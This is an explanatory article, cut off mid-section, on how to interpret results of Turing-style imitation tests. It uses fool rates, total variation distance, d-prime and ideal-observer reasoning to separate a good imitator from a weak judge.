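# When a judge is fooled in an imitation test: telling a good imitator from a weak judge

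## Imitation tests and the two explanations of a fooled judge

An imitation test is an experiment in which a judge tries to tell the genuine article from an imitation. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a computer program and must decide which is which. Researchers have also tested people who pose as members of a group they do not belong to, programs that imitate a particular individual, and software that generates text or images. The imitator is the person or system trying to pass as genuine. The judge may be a person or a program. In tests where the genuine article is human conversation, the human respondent is the person who supplies it.

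The usual result of an imitation test is a fool rate, the share of trials in which the judge takes the imitation for genuine. A high fool rate has two possible explanations, and the rate alone doesn't show which one applies. The imitation may be so close to the genuine article that there is little to notice, or the judge may have missed differences that a better judge would have caught.

### Turing's game

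The design goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) described a game played at first without a machine. The players are a man, a woman and an "interrogator" (the judge). The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions them. They type their replies so that their voices don't reveal who is who. At the end, the interrogator must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly and may lie. Asked about his hair, for example, he might describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can make the same claim.

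Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before, which makes a human impersonator the standard of comparison. The interrogator may raise any subject that can be discussed in writing, but may not demand physical demonstrations. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition problem. The sample answer to the addition problem comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, as a person's might be. Most later versions leave out the sexes and ask the judge which of two participants is the human and which is the machine.

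People have often mistaken a separate forecast in Turing's paper for a pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. That means the computer would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this forecast about the end of the century is not part of his criterion. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) credited some versions of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with meeting "Turing's criterion" of 30%, though it also proposed the stricter standard of passing for human as often as humans do. In 2014, some people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled 33% of the judges in a competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia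 of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable settings, which Turing fixed only for his forecast.

The forecast also fixes the skill of the judge, at "average". A program could fulfil it and still lose every game to an expert.

### Later formats and their chance levels

In a three-party test, the judge talks with both respondents, knows that one of them is a machine, and picks the human. A judge who guesses at random will pick the machine half the time, so the chance level is a fool rate of 50%. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known recent test of this kind. Their judges held the two conversations side by side on a split screen for five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. According to the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5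 as the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a particular character. They picked the language model LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, in 56% of games, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in about 23%.

A fool rate of 73% is as far from chance (50%) as a rate of 27%. Judges who mistake the machine for the human that often are responding to some difference between the two respondents but misinterpreting it.

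In a two-party test the judge meets one respondent and says "human" or "machine". The chance level is harder to state here, because a judge who calls everyone human has a fool rate of 100% and one who calls everyone a machine has a fool rate of zero, though neither has told people from machines. It is more useful to compare the fool rate with how often the same judges call real people human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had judges talk for five minutes with either a person or a program. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual humans 67%. Judges who could not tell GPT-4 from people would have called both human about equally often. So 54% in this format does not indicate chance performance, as 50% would in a three-party test.

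Conversation length varies too. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a two-party game with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in 60% of those against a program, for a fool rate of 40%.

Both formats let the judge choose the questions. In other tests the judge reads a finished text, so any number of judges can assess the same material. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turned 557 pairs of dialogues from Jones and Bergen's three-party experiment into a fixed test for automated judges. But a judge who only reads cannot follow up on a suspicious answer. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of Turing tests to people and to two language models. Both the people and the models were less accurate than judges who did the questioning themselves, and their overall accuracy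 was below chance.

The judge can also be a discriminator, a classifier that learns from examples to label material as genuine or imitated. Discriminators come from a machine learning method in which two programs train against each other. A generator produces imitations, the discriminator labels them, and each adjusts to the other's successes. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) credits Kannan and Vinyals, in 2016, with the first study that used a discriminator's performance to score a dialogue system. The system scores higher when the discriminator does worse.

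With equal numbers of genuine and imitated examples, a discriminator that guesses is right half the time. Some studies report one minus the discriminator's accuracy as the imitator's success. That figure also counts genuine examples mistaken for imitations, so it equals the fool rate only if both errors are equally common. In a three-party test the two figures are always equal, because a judge who chooses wrongly has taken the imitator for the genuine party and the genuine party for the imitator.

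### Two ways to reach 50%

Suppose a firm runs two three-party tests of 200 games each. In the first, the chatbot's messages follow exactly the same patterns as the human respondents'. The judge, Anna, is careful and experienced. She reads everything and asks follow-up questions, but finds nothing that distinguishes the chatbot from the human, so she guesses. She picks the chatbot in 100 games.

In the second test, a different chatbot opens every reply with "Certainly", which no human respondent does. The judge, Ben, earns a fee per game and wants to finish quickly, so he clicks on the left-hand window every time without reading. The software happens to put the chatbot on the left in 100 games. His fool rate is also 50%.

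If the firm gave each chatbot to each judge, it would get these fool rates:

| | Anna, who reads closely | Ben, who always clicks left |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that matches people in every respect | 50% | 50% |
| Chatbot that opens with "Certainly" | close to 0% | 50% |

Three of the four cells contain the same figure. The exception is the combination of a flawed imitation and an attentive judge, which the firm's two original tests did not include.

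Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes, and a little algebra shows that the ambiguity persists there. Say the imitator gives itself away in a share *p* of games, the judge catches a giveaway, when there is one, with probability *a*, and the judge guesses in all other games. The judge is then right in a share *pa* of games by detection and in half of the remainder by luck, so

fool rate = (1 − *pa*) / 2.

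The test measures the product *pa*, not *p* or *a* separately. A fool rate of 40% means that *pa* is 0.2. That could come from an imitator that slips in 20% of games against a judge who catches every slip, or from one that slips in 80% of games against a judge who catches a quarter of the slips. With a judge who catches every slip, the first imitator's fool rate would stay at 40% and the second's would fall to 10%. Playing more games gives a more precise estimate of *pa* but doesn't separate the two factors.

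The difference matters when applying the result to other judges. If the imitation matches the real thing, the fool rate should hold for them too, including experts and discriminators. If the judge was poor, the rate holds only for that judge and perhaps for others like him. Anna's 50% would therefore help a website predict whether its moderators could spot automated accounts, but Ben's would not.

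In live conversation, a new judge asks new questions. A chatbot might match people perfectly on small talk about the weekend but fail badly when asked to describe the room it is in. A result from one judge carries over to others only if the imitation is also good on the questions they would ask.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program PC Therapist fooled 50% of its judges in 1991, in a very small trial. GPT-4's fool rate thirty-three years later was 54%. Few people would conclude from these similar rates that the two programs are about equally good at imitating people. The judges and the conditions differed, and the fool rates alone do not show how much they contributed to each result.

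### The same problem in three fields

Philosophers, machine-learning researchers and experimenters who work with human judges have all run into this problem. Ned Block raised it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) as an objection to defining intelligence by a judge's verdict. He argued that judges may discriminate too well and reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, or may be "too easily fooled by mindless machines".

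Block's example of the second danger was ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. It needs only about two hundred lines of code. ELIZA looks for keywords in the user's message and gives a stock reply to the one that comes highest in a fixed ranking. "Father" outranks "everybody", so the message "My father is afraid of everybody" produces a question about the user's father. When it finds no keyword, the program may bring back an earlier remark that contained the word "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private.

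Yet Block noted that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. The program was equally crude in both situations, but the people using it differed in how suspicious they were and how much they knew about machines. Block thought it silly to make the nature of thought depend on such differences. He proposed requiring sensible replies to all possible remarks, "whatever they may be", so that the result would not depend on whether a judge thought of clever questions. This removes the judge from the definition, but it is of limited use to an experimenter, who can ask only some of the possible questions and still needs someone to assess the answers.

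The same difficulty arose in machine learning with discriminators. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, warned that low accuracy might come from "a poor discriminative model", since a discriminator that labels at random, or labels every dialogue the same way, gives the imitator a success score of 0.5. There was soon evidence that human judges also miss detectable differences. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* describes a 2017 study by Bruni and Fernandez in which people and discriminators judged 900 dialogue passages. The discriminators did better, possibly because they picked up patterns that people do not see, and they seldom agreed with the human judges.

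Experimenters stated the problem explicitly in 2026. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish a failure of encoding, where the texts hold no information about their source, from a failure of readout, where the judge misses information that is there. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish and wrote that accuracy alone cannot show whether errors reflect "skilful mimicry or limited judging competence".

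Whether passing such a test shows intelligence is a separate question. Block argues that intelligence depends on how a system processes information internally, so a machine might reply sensibly to anything and still have none. Whether or not he is right, a judge may be fooled because the imitation is good or because the judge is inattentive. Bergen told UC San Diego that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than the kind of intelligence Turing probably had in mind. A fool rate is an equally ambiguous measure of humanlikeness, because a program can seem humanlike to one judge and obviously mechanical to another.

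## What a fooled judge proves

In the formula (1 − *pa*) / 2, the imitator's slips and the judge's alertness appear only as a product. To separate them, a tester needs a standard that doesn't depend on the particular judge. The standard used in statistics is the best possible judge, who knows how often people and the imitator each produce any given text and always names the more likely source. Even this judge makes mistakes when genuine and imitated material overlap. The rate of those mistakes measures how good the imitation is, and any additional mistakes by an actual judge are due to that judge's weakness.

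### The lowest possible error

The amount of overlap depends on the total variation distance (TV), which measures, from 0 to 1, how far two distributions differ. For each possible message, there is a gap between the probability that a person sends it and the probability that the imitator does. TV is half the sum of the sizes of these gaps. It is 0 if the person and the imitator are equally likely to send each message, and 1 if no message could come from both. It is also the share of the imitator's output that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

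Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the lowest possible error for a judge who sees genuine and imitated texts in equal numbers. The best possible judge names the likelier source of each text and is therefore wrong only when the text came from the less likely one. Adding up those cases over all texts gives

lowest possible error = (1 − TV) / 2.

At a TV of 0 this is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. At a TV of 1 it is zero. Anywhere in between, some error remains that no amount of skill can remove. An actual judge's error therefore has two parts:

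judge's error = (1 − TV) / 2 + the judge's excess.

The earlier formula covers the special case in which an imitator gives itself away completely in a share *p* of games and is indistinguishable from a person in the rest. TV then equals *p*, and the lowest possible error is (1 − *p*) / 2. A judge who catches a share *a* of the giveaways has an excess error of *p*(1 − *a*) / 2.

"Error" here covers all wrong verdicts, including those on genuine items. The error rate equals the fool rate in a three-party test, but the two rates can differ widely in a two-party test.

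### An imitator that never makes typos

Suppose 30% of human messages contain a typo, the imitator's messages never do, and nothing else differs. A judge sees 100 human messages and 100 imitated ones, one at a time. Thirty contain typos and must be human. Of the 170 clean messages, 100 come from the imitator and 70 from people, so the best policy is to call every clean message an imitation. The judge is then wrong about the 70 clean human messages out of 200 messages in total, an error rate of 0.35. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.3, so the formula (1 − TV)/2 also gives 0.35.

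The best possible judge never mistakes this imitator for a human, so the fool rate is zero. More than a third of the judge's verdicts are still wrong, and in all 70 of those mistakes it took a real person for an imitator.

A judge who ignores typos can only guess, and is wrong half the time. Of that 0.5 error rate, 0.35 is due to the imitation and 0.15 to the judge.

Suppose the judge now sees ten messages from the same source, with typos occurring independently. A person sends ten clean messages with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. The best possible judge is wrong only in those cases, and since half the sources are human, the error is about 0.014. The judge who ignores typos is still wrong half the time, so the part of the error due to the judge has grown from 0.15 to about 0.49.

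| | Error on one message | Error on ten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible judge | 0.35 | 0.014 |
| Judge who notices half of all typos | 0.425 | 0.098 |
| Judge who ignores typos | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A longer test greatly helps even a moderately attentive judge, but it does not help one who ignores the only clue. That judge scores 50% in both tests, so someone who saw only those results might conclude that the imitation was excellent, even though it is easy to detect with ten messages.

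*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if the two sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. But real messages from one person are not independent. Suppose that 30% of people make a typo in every message and the other 70% never make any. A single message looks the same as before, but nine more add no information, so the best possible error stays at 0.35. Schnell points out that more text cannot hurt the best possible judge but may not help.

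The imitation's share of the error also depends on which humans take part. If the human respondents were copy editors who made typos in only 2% of their messages, the best possible error on one message would rise to 0.49 without any change to the imitator. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, and cites a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of these human-written essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. The detectors relied at least partly on how predictable the wording was. Predictable wording can be a sign of a machine, but in some collections of texts it can instead be a sign of a careful second-language writer.

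A judge can also notice every clue and still make unnecessary mistakes. In the one-message test, a clean message has a 59% chance of being an imitation, and the best policy is to choose the likelier answer every time. A judge who knew the odds might instead call 59% of clean messages imitations and the rest human, which would raise the error from 0.35 to about 0.41. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, looked for this habit in people who had to tell light discs from dark ones in visual noise. Practised observers gave more consistent answers than this habit would produce. The experiments did not settle whether inexperienced people behave this way, and many Turing test judges are inexperienced.

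### What success and failure show

No judge can do better than (1 − TV) / 2. If TV were 0, every judge would be wrong half the time in the long run, so an error reliably below 50% proves that the two sources differ. It also sets a minimum on how much:

TV ≥ 1 − 2 × error.

A judge who is wrong 40% of the time shows that the total variation distance between the imitator and the original is at least 0.2. One such judge is enough to show this, no matter how many others fail, provided the tester didn't pick the luckiest judge from a large group.

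A fooled judge doesn't prove that there was no difference to find. A judge can have a 50% error rate at any total variation distance (TV) from 0 to 1. In the ten-message typo test, for example, TV is 0.97, but the inattentive judge still performs at chance.

"Success" has to mean accuracy on genuine and imitated items together, not just a low fool rate. Success proves that the imitation differs from the genuine items, but the difference may not be interesting. For example, if the chatbot's replies always arrive after exactly two seconds, a judge could identify it from the timing alone.

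### Fool rates above 50%

A fool rate reliably above 50% in a three-party test also proves a difference between the human and the machine. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 fooled judges in 73% of games, so someone who reversed every verdict would have been wrong in only 27%. By the formula above, the TV between the two possible arrangements (human on the left and machine on the right, or the other way round) must be at least 0.46.

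The typo example shows how this can happen if the imitator puts a typo in every message while people still put one in 30% of theirs. A judge who compares one message from each, and believes that typos are a sign of a human, will choose the imitator whenever the person's message is clean, which is 70% of the time. In the other 30%, both messages contain typos and the judge guesses, choosing the imitator half the time, so the total fool rate is 85%. A perfect copy of a person would have a fool rate of only 50%, even though it is the better imitation.

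In a two-party test, the corresponding warning sign is a fool rate above the rate for real people, not one above 50%.

Zhao and colleagues found a judge that misread a clue in this way. They showed judges two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by GPT-4, and used *d'* ("d-prime") to measure how well the judges told them apart. A *d'* of zero means the judge can't tell them apart, and a negative value means it is systematically wrong. GPT-4's answers tended to be longer. When GPT-4 was the judge and was asked to pick the AI's answer, it correctly associated length with the AI, and its *d'* was 0.79. When it was asked to pick the human's answer, it associated length with the human, and its *d'* was −1.11. Both tasks used texts from the same two sources, so this reversal must come from the judge.

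Researchers disagree about whether a score above 50% should count as a better pass. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), Jones and Bergen require only that the machine's success rate not be significantly below 50%, which 73% clearly satisfies. The same paper argues that a machine should never "outperform" humans in such a test and that its best possible score is 50%. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) likewise describes the Turing test as a test of indistinguishability rather than misidentification. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen consider whether models might pass through "cheap tricks", such as grammar and vocabulary that judges wouldn't expect from an AI. A score of 50% indicates a closer resemblance to people than 73% does, but 73% is more alarming for someone worried about fraud.

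### Imitators that repeat themselves

A judge who sees one item at a time can't detect some differences between imitators and people. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) gives a simple case in which people choose at random from a set of acceptable sentences. One imitator also chooses at random from that set, while another always repeats one sentence from it. A judge who doesn't know the imitator's habits can only check whether a sentence is something a person might write. Every sentence passes, so the judge's error rate is 50% for both imitators.

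If there are 1,000 acceptable sentences, the best possible judge would be wrong about the repetitive imitator only once in 2,000 verdicts. An ordinary judge could compare two sentences from the same source and call the source an imitator if they match. This judge would do as well, because two human sentences would match only once in 1,000 pairs.

Hashimoto and colleagues found a similar effect in programs that wrote news headlines. They asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was, then measured how well a simple classifier could use the average rating to tell human sentences from generated ones. A second version of the classifier also used the probability that the program gave to each sentence, which reveals when a program sticks to a narrow range of safe choices.

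They tried the headline program at two temperatures. At a lower temperature, a program chooses its most probable words more often, so its output is more conventional. Lowering the temperature made the headlines harder to detect from the human ratings alone, and the classifier's error rose from 29% to 46%. But the error of the classifier that used both kinds of information fell from about 27% to 13%. A test based only on the ratings would have counted the change as an improvement, although it made the program's headlines easier to tell from those written by people.

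Even the 13% is only an upper estimate of the lowest possible error, because a judge with more information might do better. Hashimoto and colleagues say such a measurement may reveal a poor model but "cannot certify that it is good".

### Weak questions

In a conversation, the judge also influences what there is to notice. Schnell treats each way of choosing questions as a separate experiment with its own TV. Once the rules fix the number of questions and the permitted subjects, the lowest possible error is the one achievable with the most revealing line of questioning.

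A chatbot might talk about weekends exactly as people do but give itself away in 80% of games if the judge asks about something it said earlier. With good questions, a judge's lowest possible error rate is 0.1. A judge who asks only about weekends will be wrong half the time even if she reads every reply perfectly, so the extra 0.4 comes entirely from her questions. Experts who study her transcripts afterwards won't do any better, because nothing in the replies distinguishes the chatbot from a person. An evaluation based on finished transcripts can therefore compare how well judges interpret replies, but not their skill at asking questions.

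Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues noted in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (2012) that questions chosen in advance may be useless for telling the respondents apart. An interrogator can do better by adapting the next question to the last answer. They also described how a poor imitator can distract the judge and steer the conversation towards subjects that reveal as little as possible.

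In this accounting, a clever evasion counts against the judge rather than earning the imitator credit if a permitted follow-up question would have exposed it. But the judge isn't at fault for failing to ask a question that the time limit rules out, because the best possible judge would face the same limit. For example, a judge in a five-minute game can't be blamed for not asking a revealing question that takes ten minutes to set up.

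### Judge efficiency

Researchers who study vision and hearing have long compared people with an ideal observer, which Geisler defines as a hypothetical device that performs a perceptual task optimally with the available information. The best possible judge is the same idea applied to an imitation test.

The comparison uses *d'*. Suppose each item gives the judge some amount of evidence that its source is human. The amount varies from item to item, and plotting it produces one bell curve for genuine items and another for imitations. If the curves have the same width, *d'* is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. For a judge who sees one item at a time and doesn't favour either answer, Murray and colleagues give the formula

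*d'* = 2Φ⁻¹(proportion correct),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a choice between two items, the ASA Standards of the Acoustical Society of America use √2 in place of 2. Efficiency is then

efficiency = (*d'* of the judge / *d'* of the best possible judge)².

If the best possible judge would be right 84% of the time, that judge's *d'* is about 2. An actual judge who is right 69% of the time has a *d'* of about 1, and the efficiency is (1/2)², or 25%. The ratio is squared because *d'* grows with the square root of the amount of independent evidence, so this judge does as well as the best possible judge would with a quarter of the evidence. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, a medical imaging study, describes efficiency as the fraction of the relevant information that an observer is using. People reach up to about 50% in perceptual decisions,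 according to *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*. That figure comes from tasks such as comparing sizes, so researchers have to measure efficiency separately for judging conversations.

Judges with the same accuracy can differ in efficiency. Someone who is right 55% of the time may be doing nearly as well as possible if the imitation is very good, or wasting nearly all the evidence if it is poor. But efficiency is a squared ratio, which removes the minus sign, so a judge who reads the clues backwards can seem fairly efficient. A report should therefore give *d'* as well. The calculation works best when many small clues add up, because a single decisive typo doesn't produce anything like a bell curve. If the imitation is perfect, even the best possible judge has a *d'* of zero, so the ratio is undefined and can't distinguish Anna, the careful judge,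 from Ben, who always clicks left.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

If TV is 0, no judge can tell the two sources apart. Otherwise, calling them "indistinguishable" is incomplete without specifying which judges can't tell them apart.

Cryptographers include the judges in their definition of a good imitation. Consider a program that expands a secret key of 128 random bits into a string of a million bits. A judge with unlimited time could try every possible key to see whether any produced the string. A truly random string would almost certainly match none of them, so this judge would hardly ever be wrong, and TV is very close to 1. But there are far too many keys to try in practice. For well-designed programs of this kind, cryptographers believe that no practical method does noticeably better than guessing.

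Cryptographers call two sources computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The definition covers all efficient algorithms, including those nobody has thought of yet. A Turing test uses only a sample of judges and has no comparable way to rule out a better one.

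Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explicitly include the choice of judge in their general definition of a Turing test. The tester draws a judge from a stated population, which is people in the classical version. In their example of a "canine test", other dogs judge which respondent is a dog. They also report a remark by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, that a test is "also testing the tester".

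Some philosophers have made a similar point as a criticism of Turing's test. *Normality and the Turing Test* cites Diane Proudfoot's argument that the test evaluates the observer's reaction to the machine rather than the machine's behaviour. Her argument describes Ben's results well enough, but it goes too far for imitation tests in general, because an attentive judge's reaction depends heavily on what the machine does.

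Adding judges to a class can lower the smallest error that any of them achieves, but can't raise it. An imitator that fools students in a five-minute chat may not fool specialists in an hour-long one, or software that counts punctuation marks. Discriminators of limited size form another class. Hernández-Orallo (2020) argued that machines should replace humans as judges in tests of machine intelligence. That might make the judging more exacting, but the verdict would still apply only to the machines used as judges. *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (2010) proves that for every judge that is a computer program, some program can pass its test. However, no general procedure can construct the successful program from a description of the judge.

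### How much evidence a fooled judge provides

A single fooled judge can still be informative. The amount of evidence depends on how much more often good imitators fool that judge than poor ones do:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the imitation is good / probability of the result if it is poor.

The new odds that the imitation is good are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose good imitators fool an attentive judge in 50% of games and poor ones fool her in 10%. One fooled game then has a ratio of 5, so a tester who started with even odds should now consider a good imitation five times as likely as a poor one. Both kinds of imitator fool Ben in 50% of games, so his ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of any judge whom good and poor imitators fool equally often, whatever the rate.

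Repeating the game greatly widens the gap between judges. If the attentive judge is fooled in 10 of 20 games, the combined ratio is about 27,000 in favour of a good imitation. For a judge whom poor imitators fool 45% of the time, the same result gives a ratio of about 1.1. Ben's ratio stays at 1 after any number of games.

What a fooled judge proves also depends on the starting odds. Schnell describes a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 19. If half of all essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has a 95% chance of being AI-written. If only 1% are, the chance is about 16%. Similarly, if nearly all the chatbots in a competition are poor, the winner is probably poor too, even if it fooled one judge.

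To calculate the likelihood ratio, a tester needs to know how often poor imitations fool the judge. The tester cannot learn this from a single imitator of unknown quality, even over thousands of games. The tester has to give the same judge some imitations that a competent person should catch.

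## Setting up a test that checks the judge as well

### A human impersonator for comparison

In Turing's own game, a man poses as a woman, and his imitation can be compared with the machine's. A careless interrogator makes both look better, so the machine gains no advantage over the man.

The earlier formula, fool rate = (1 − *pa*) / 2, shows what this comparison achieves. Rearranging it gives 1 − 2 × fool rate = *pa*, the product of the imitator's slips and the judge's alertness. Dividing the machine's figure by the man's removes the judge:

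(1 − 2 × machine's fool rate) / (1 − 2 × man's fool rate) = machine's *p* / man's *p*.

Suppose the man fools a judge in 40% of games and the machine does so in 30%. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.2, so the machine gives itself away twice as often as the man. A judge half as alert would be fooled in 45% and 40% of games, and the ratio would still be 2.

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at catching both imitators, but a judge might recognise a chatbot's stock phrases and overlook a man's mistakes about women's lives. The calculation also gives no result when the judge catches neither imitator. Ben, who always clicks on the left-hand window, would be wrong half the time with either one. The machine would have equalled the man by Turing's criterion, but the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

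Most modern tests leave out the human impersonator. Wellyanto and colleagues brought one back in their Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge chats with an acquaintance, the "target", and with an impersonator who also knows the target, then has to pick out the target. For a baseline, ten groups of three people who knew each other well took turns in the three roles. They had up to ten minutes per round to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds.

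The researchers then built a system to impersonate one of them, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, his personality scores and autobiography, and relevant excerpts from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one of the players was a machine. In some rounds the researcher was absent, and the system competed with a friend who was pretending to be him. The judges chose the system in 7 of these 10 rounds. In the other rounds the system played against the researcher himself, and the judges chose him in 13 of 20, for a fool rate of 35%.

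These results measure different things, because a system can imitate someone better than his friends do and still be easy to tell from him. Wellyanto and colleagues separate three claims: that the system outdoes a human impersonator, that it beats the author, and that nobody can distinguish it from him. Only the last implies a fool rate of 50% against the author. Neither of their results differs reliably from chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the 7 out of 10 runs from 40% to 89%.

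Turing's comparison would be between the system's fool rate of 35% and the 43% that human impersonators achieved in the baseline. Taken at face value, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.13, so the system gave itself away a little more than twice as often as a human impersonator. But the baseline judges' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. That range includes 50%, so the human impersonators may have given away nothing that these judges could catch, in which case the ratio is meaningless. The two sets of games also involved different people.

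The rules may have held the judges back, since players could forfeit a prize for asking personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what one friend had given another for a birthday. The experiment has no condition in which the judges clearly succeeded, so a reader can't tell whether the system was hard to catch or whether these judges, under these rules, would have struggled to catch anyone.

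### Sensitivity and criterion

In a two-party test, the fool rate also depends on how readily the judge says "human". The judge gives that answer whenever the evidence that the respondent is human exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. The more suspicious the judge, the higher the criterion.

Moving the cut-off changes how often the judge calls machines human, but it changes the rate for people too. It doesn't change the judge's sensitivity, *d'*, which the tester can calculate from the two rates:

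*d'* = Φ⁻¹(share of people called human) − Φ⁻¹(fool rate).

Jones and Bergen recruited 500 participants for their 2024 two-party test through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some were the human respondents, and the others each judged one conversation. For the rates given earlier (67% for people, 54% for GPT-4 and 22% for ELIZA), the values of Φ⁻¹ are 0.44, 0.10 and −0.77, so *d'* is 0.34 for GPT-4 and 1.21 for ELIZA. Judges this sensitive would be right about 57% of the time with GPT-4 and 73% with ELIZA if there were equal numbers of people and machines and the cut-off was midway between the centres of the two bell curves.

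The next table keeps both values of *d'* fixed and changes only the criterion. The middle row gives the actual results, and the other two are calculated from the formula.

| Judges | People called human | GPT-4 called human | ELIZA called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 40% | 28% | 7% |
| As in the experiment | 67% | 54% | 22% |
| Trusting | 90% | 83% | 53% |

GPT-4's fool rate could be anywhere from 28% to 83% without any change in the program or in the judges' ability to recognise it. Trusting judges would have given ELIZA a rate of 53%, almost the same as GPT-4 received from the actual judges.

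Jones and Bergen used 50% as the pass mark, although it isn't the chance level in this format. They found no significant difference between 50% and GPT-4's rate of 54%, and concluded that it had passed. But the gap between GPT-4 and people was statistically significant (p = 0.017). The judges could tell the two apart, if only slightly, so the title *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* claims more than the results support. The 54% is still a useful estimate of how often a person who meets GPT-4 in such a chat will believe it is human.

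A judge's criterion depends partly on how many machines the judge expects to meet. Three of the four kinds of respondent in this test were machines. If the four groups of judges were the same size, they said "human" about 48% of the time, although only a quarter of the respondents were people. Expectations can also drift over the years. Jones and Bergen suggest that people mistake more humans for machines as their opinion of AI rises. A tester can limit the problem by telling every judge the true proportion of machines. A report of a two-party test should give the rate for people alongside the fool rate, since calculating *d'* requires both.

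Sensitivity also makes separate experiments easier to compare. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports an earlier public online test in which judges called people human in 66% of games, the best version of GPT-4 in 49.7% and ELIZA in 22%. Those rates give a *d'* of 0.42 for GPT-4 and 1.18 for ELIZA. The internet volunteers were therefore about as good at recognising ELIZA as the paid participants, so it is more reasonable to compare the two groups' results for GPT-4.

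The three-party format removes most of the criterion problem. A judge who must pick one of two respondents can't call both of them human, and a habit of choosing the left-hand window cancels out if the software assigns the sides at random. But each verdict then also depends on the particular human respondent, which Jones and Bergen mention as a reason for preferring the two-party format.

The benefit exists only if the judge has to choose between the two respondents. *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) describes the 2014 event at the Royal Society in London where Eugene Goostman achieved its 33%. Thirty judges each held five paired conversations with a machine and a hidden human. They knew each pair contained one machine and one human, but the score sheet let them mark each respondent as human, machine or "unsure". A judge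 could therefore mark both as human, or decline to decide. Chance performance on such a sheet isn't 50%, and the fool rate depends on whether the organisers count "unsure" as a mistake.

Whoever designs the test also has to decide whether the person who gives the verdict should ask the questions. The earlier finding that transcript readers were less accurate than live judges came from comparing two different groups of people. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the comparison with students from a single university. The live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original gap was 16 points, so part of it may have come from the difference between the groups.

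### Known-answer checks

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans ran imitation games between people that included checks on the judging. They wanted to know whether someone can learn to talk like a member of a group without belonging to it. In one experiment, colour-blind people posed as people with normal colour vision to a judge who had it. Colour-blind people have listened to talk about colour all their lives, so Collins and Evans expected the judge to do no better than guess, and they called this the chance condition.

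They then reversed the roles, so that people with normal vision posed as colour-blind to a colour-blind judge. Most people with normal vision have had little chance to learn how colour-blind people talk about their experience, so the judge should catch them. The judges did much better in this condition, called the identify condition. This showed that a judge could detect an impostor through typed questions and answers when the imitation was flawed. However, the judges in the two conditions were different people, so the comparison tests the procedure more than it tests any individual judge.

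Collins and Evans summarised the verdicts with an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) / all verdicts.

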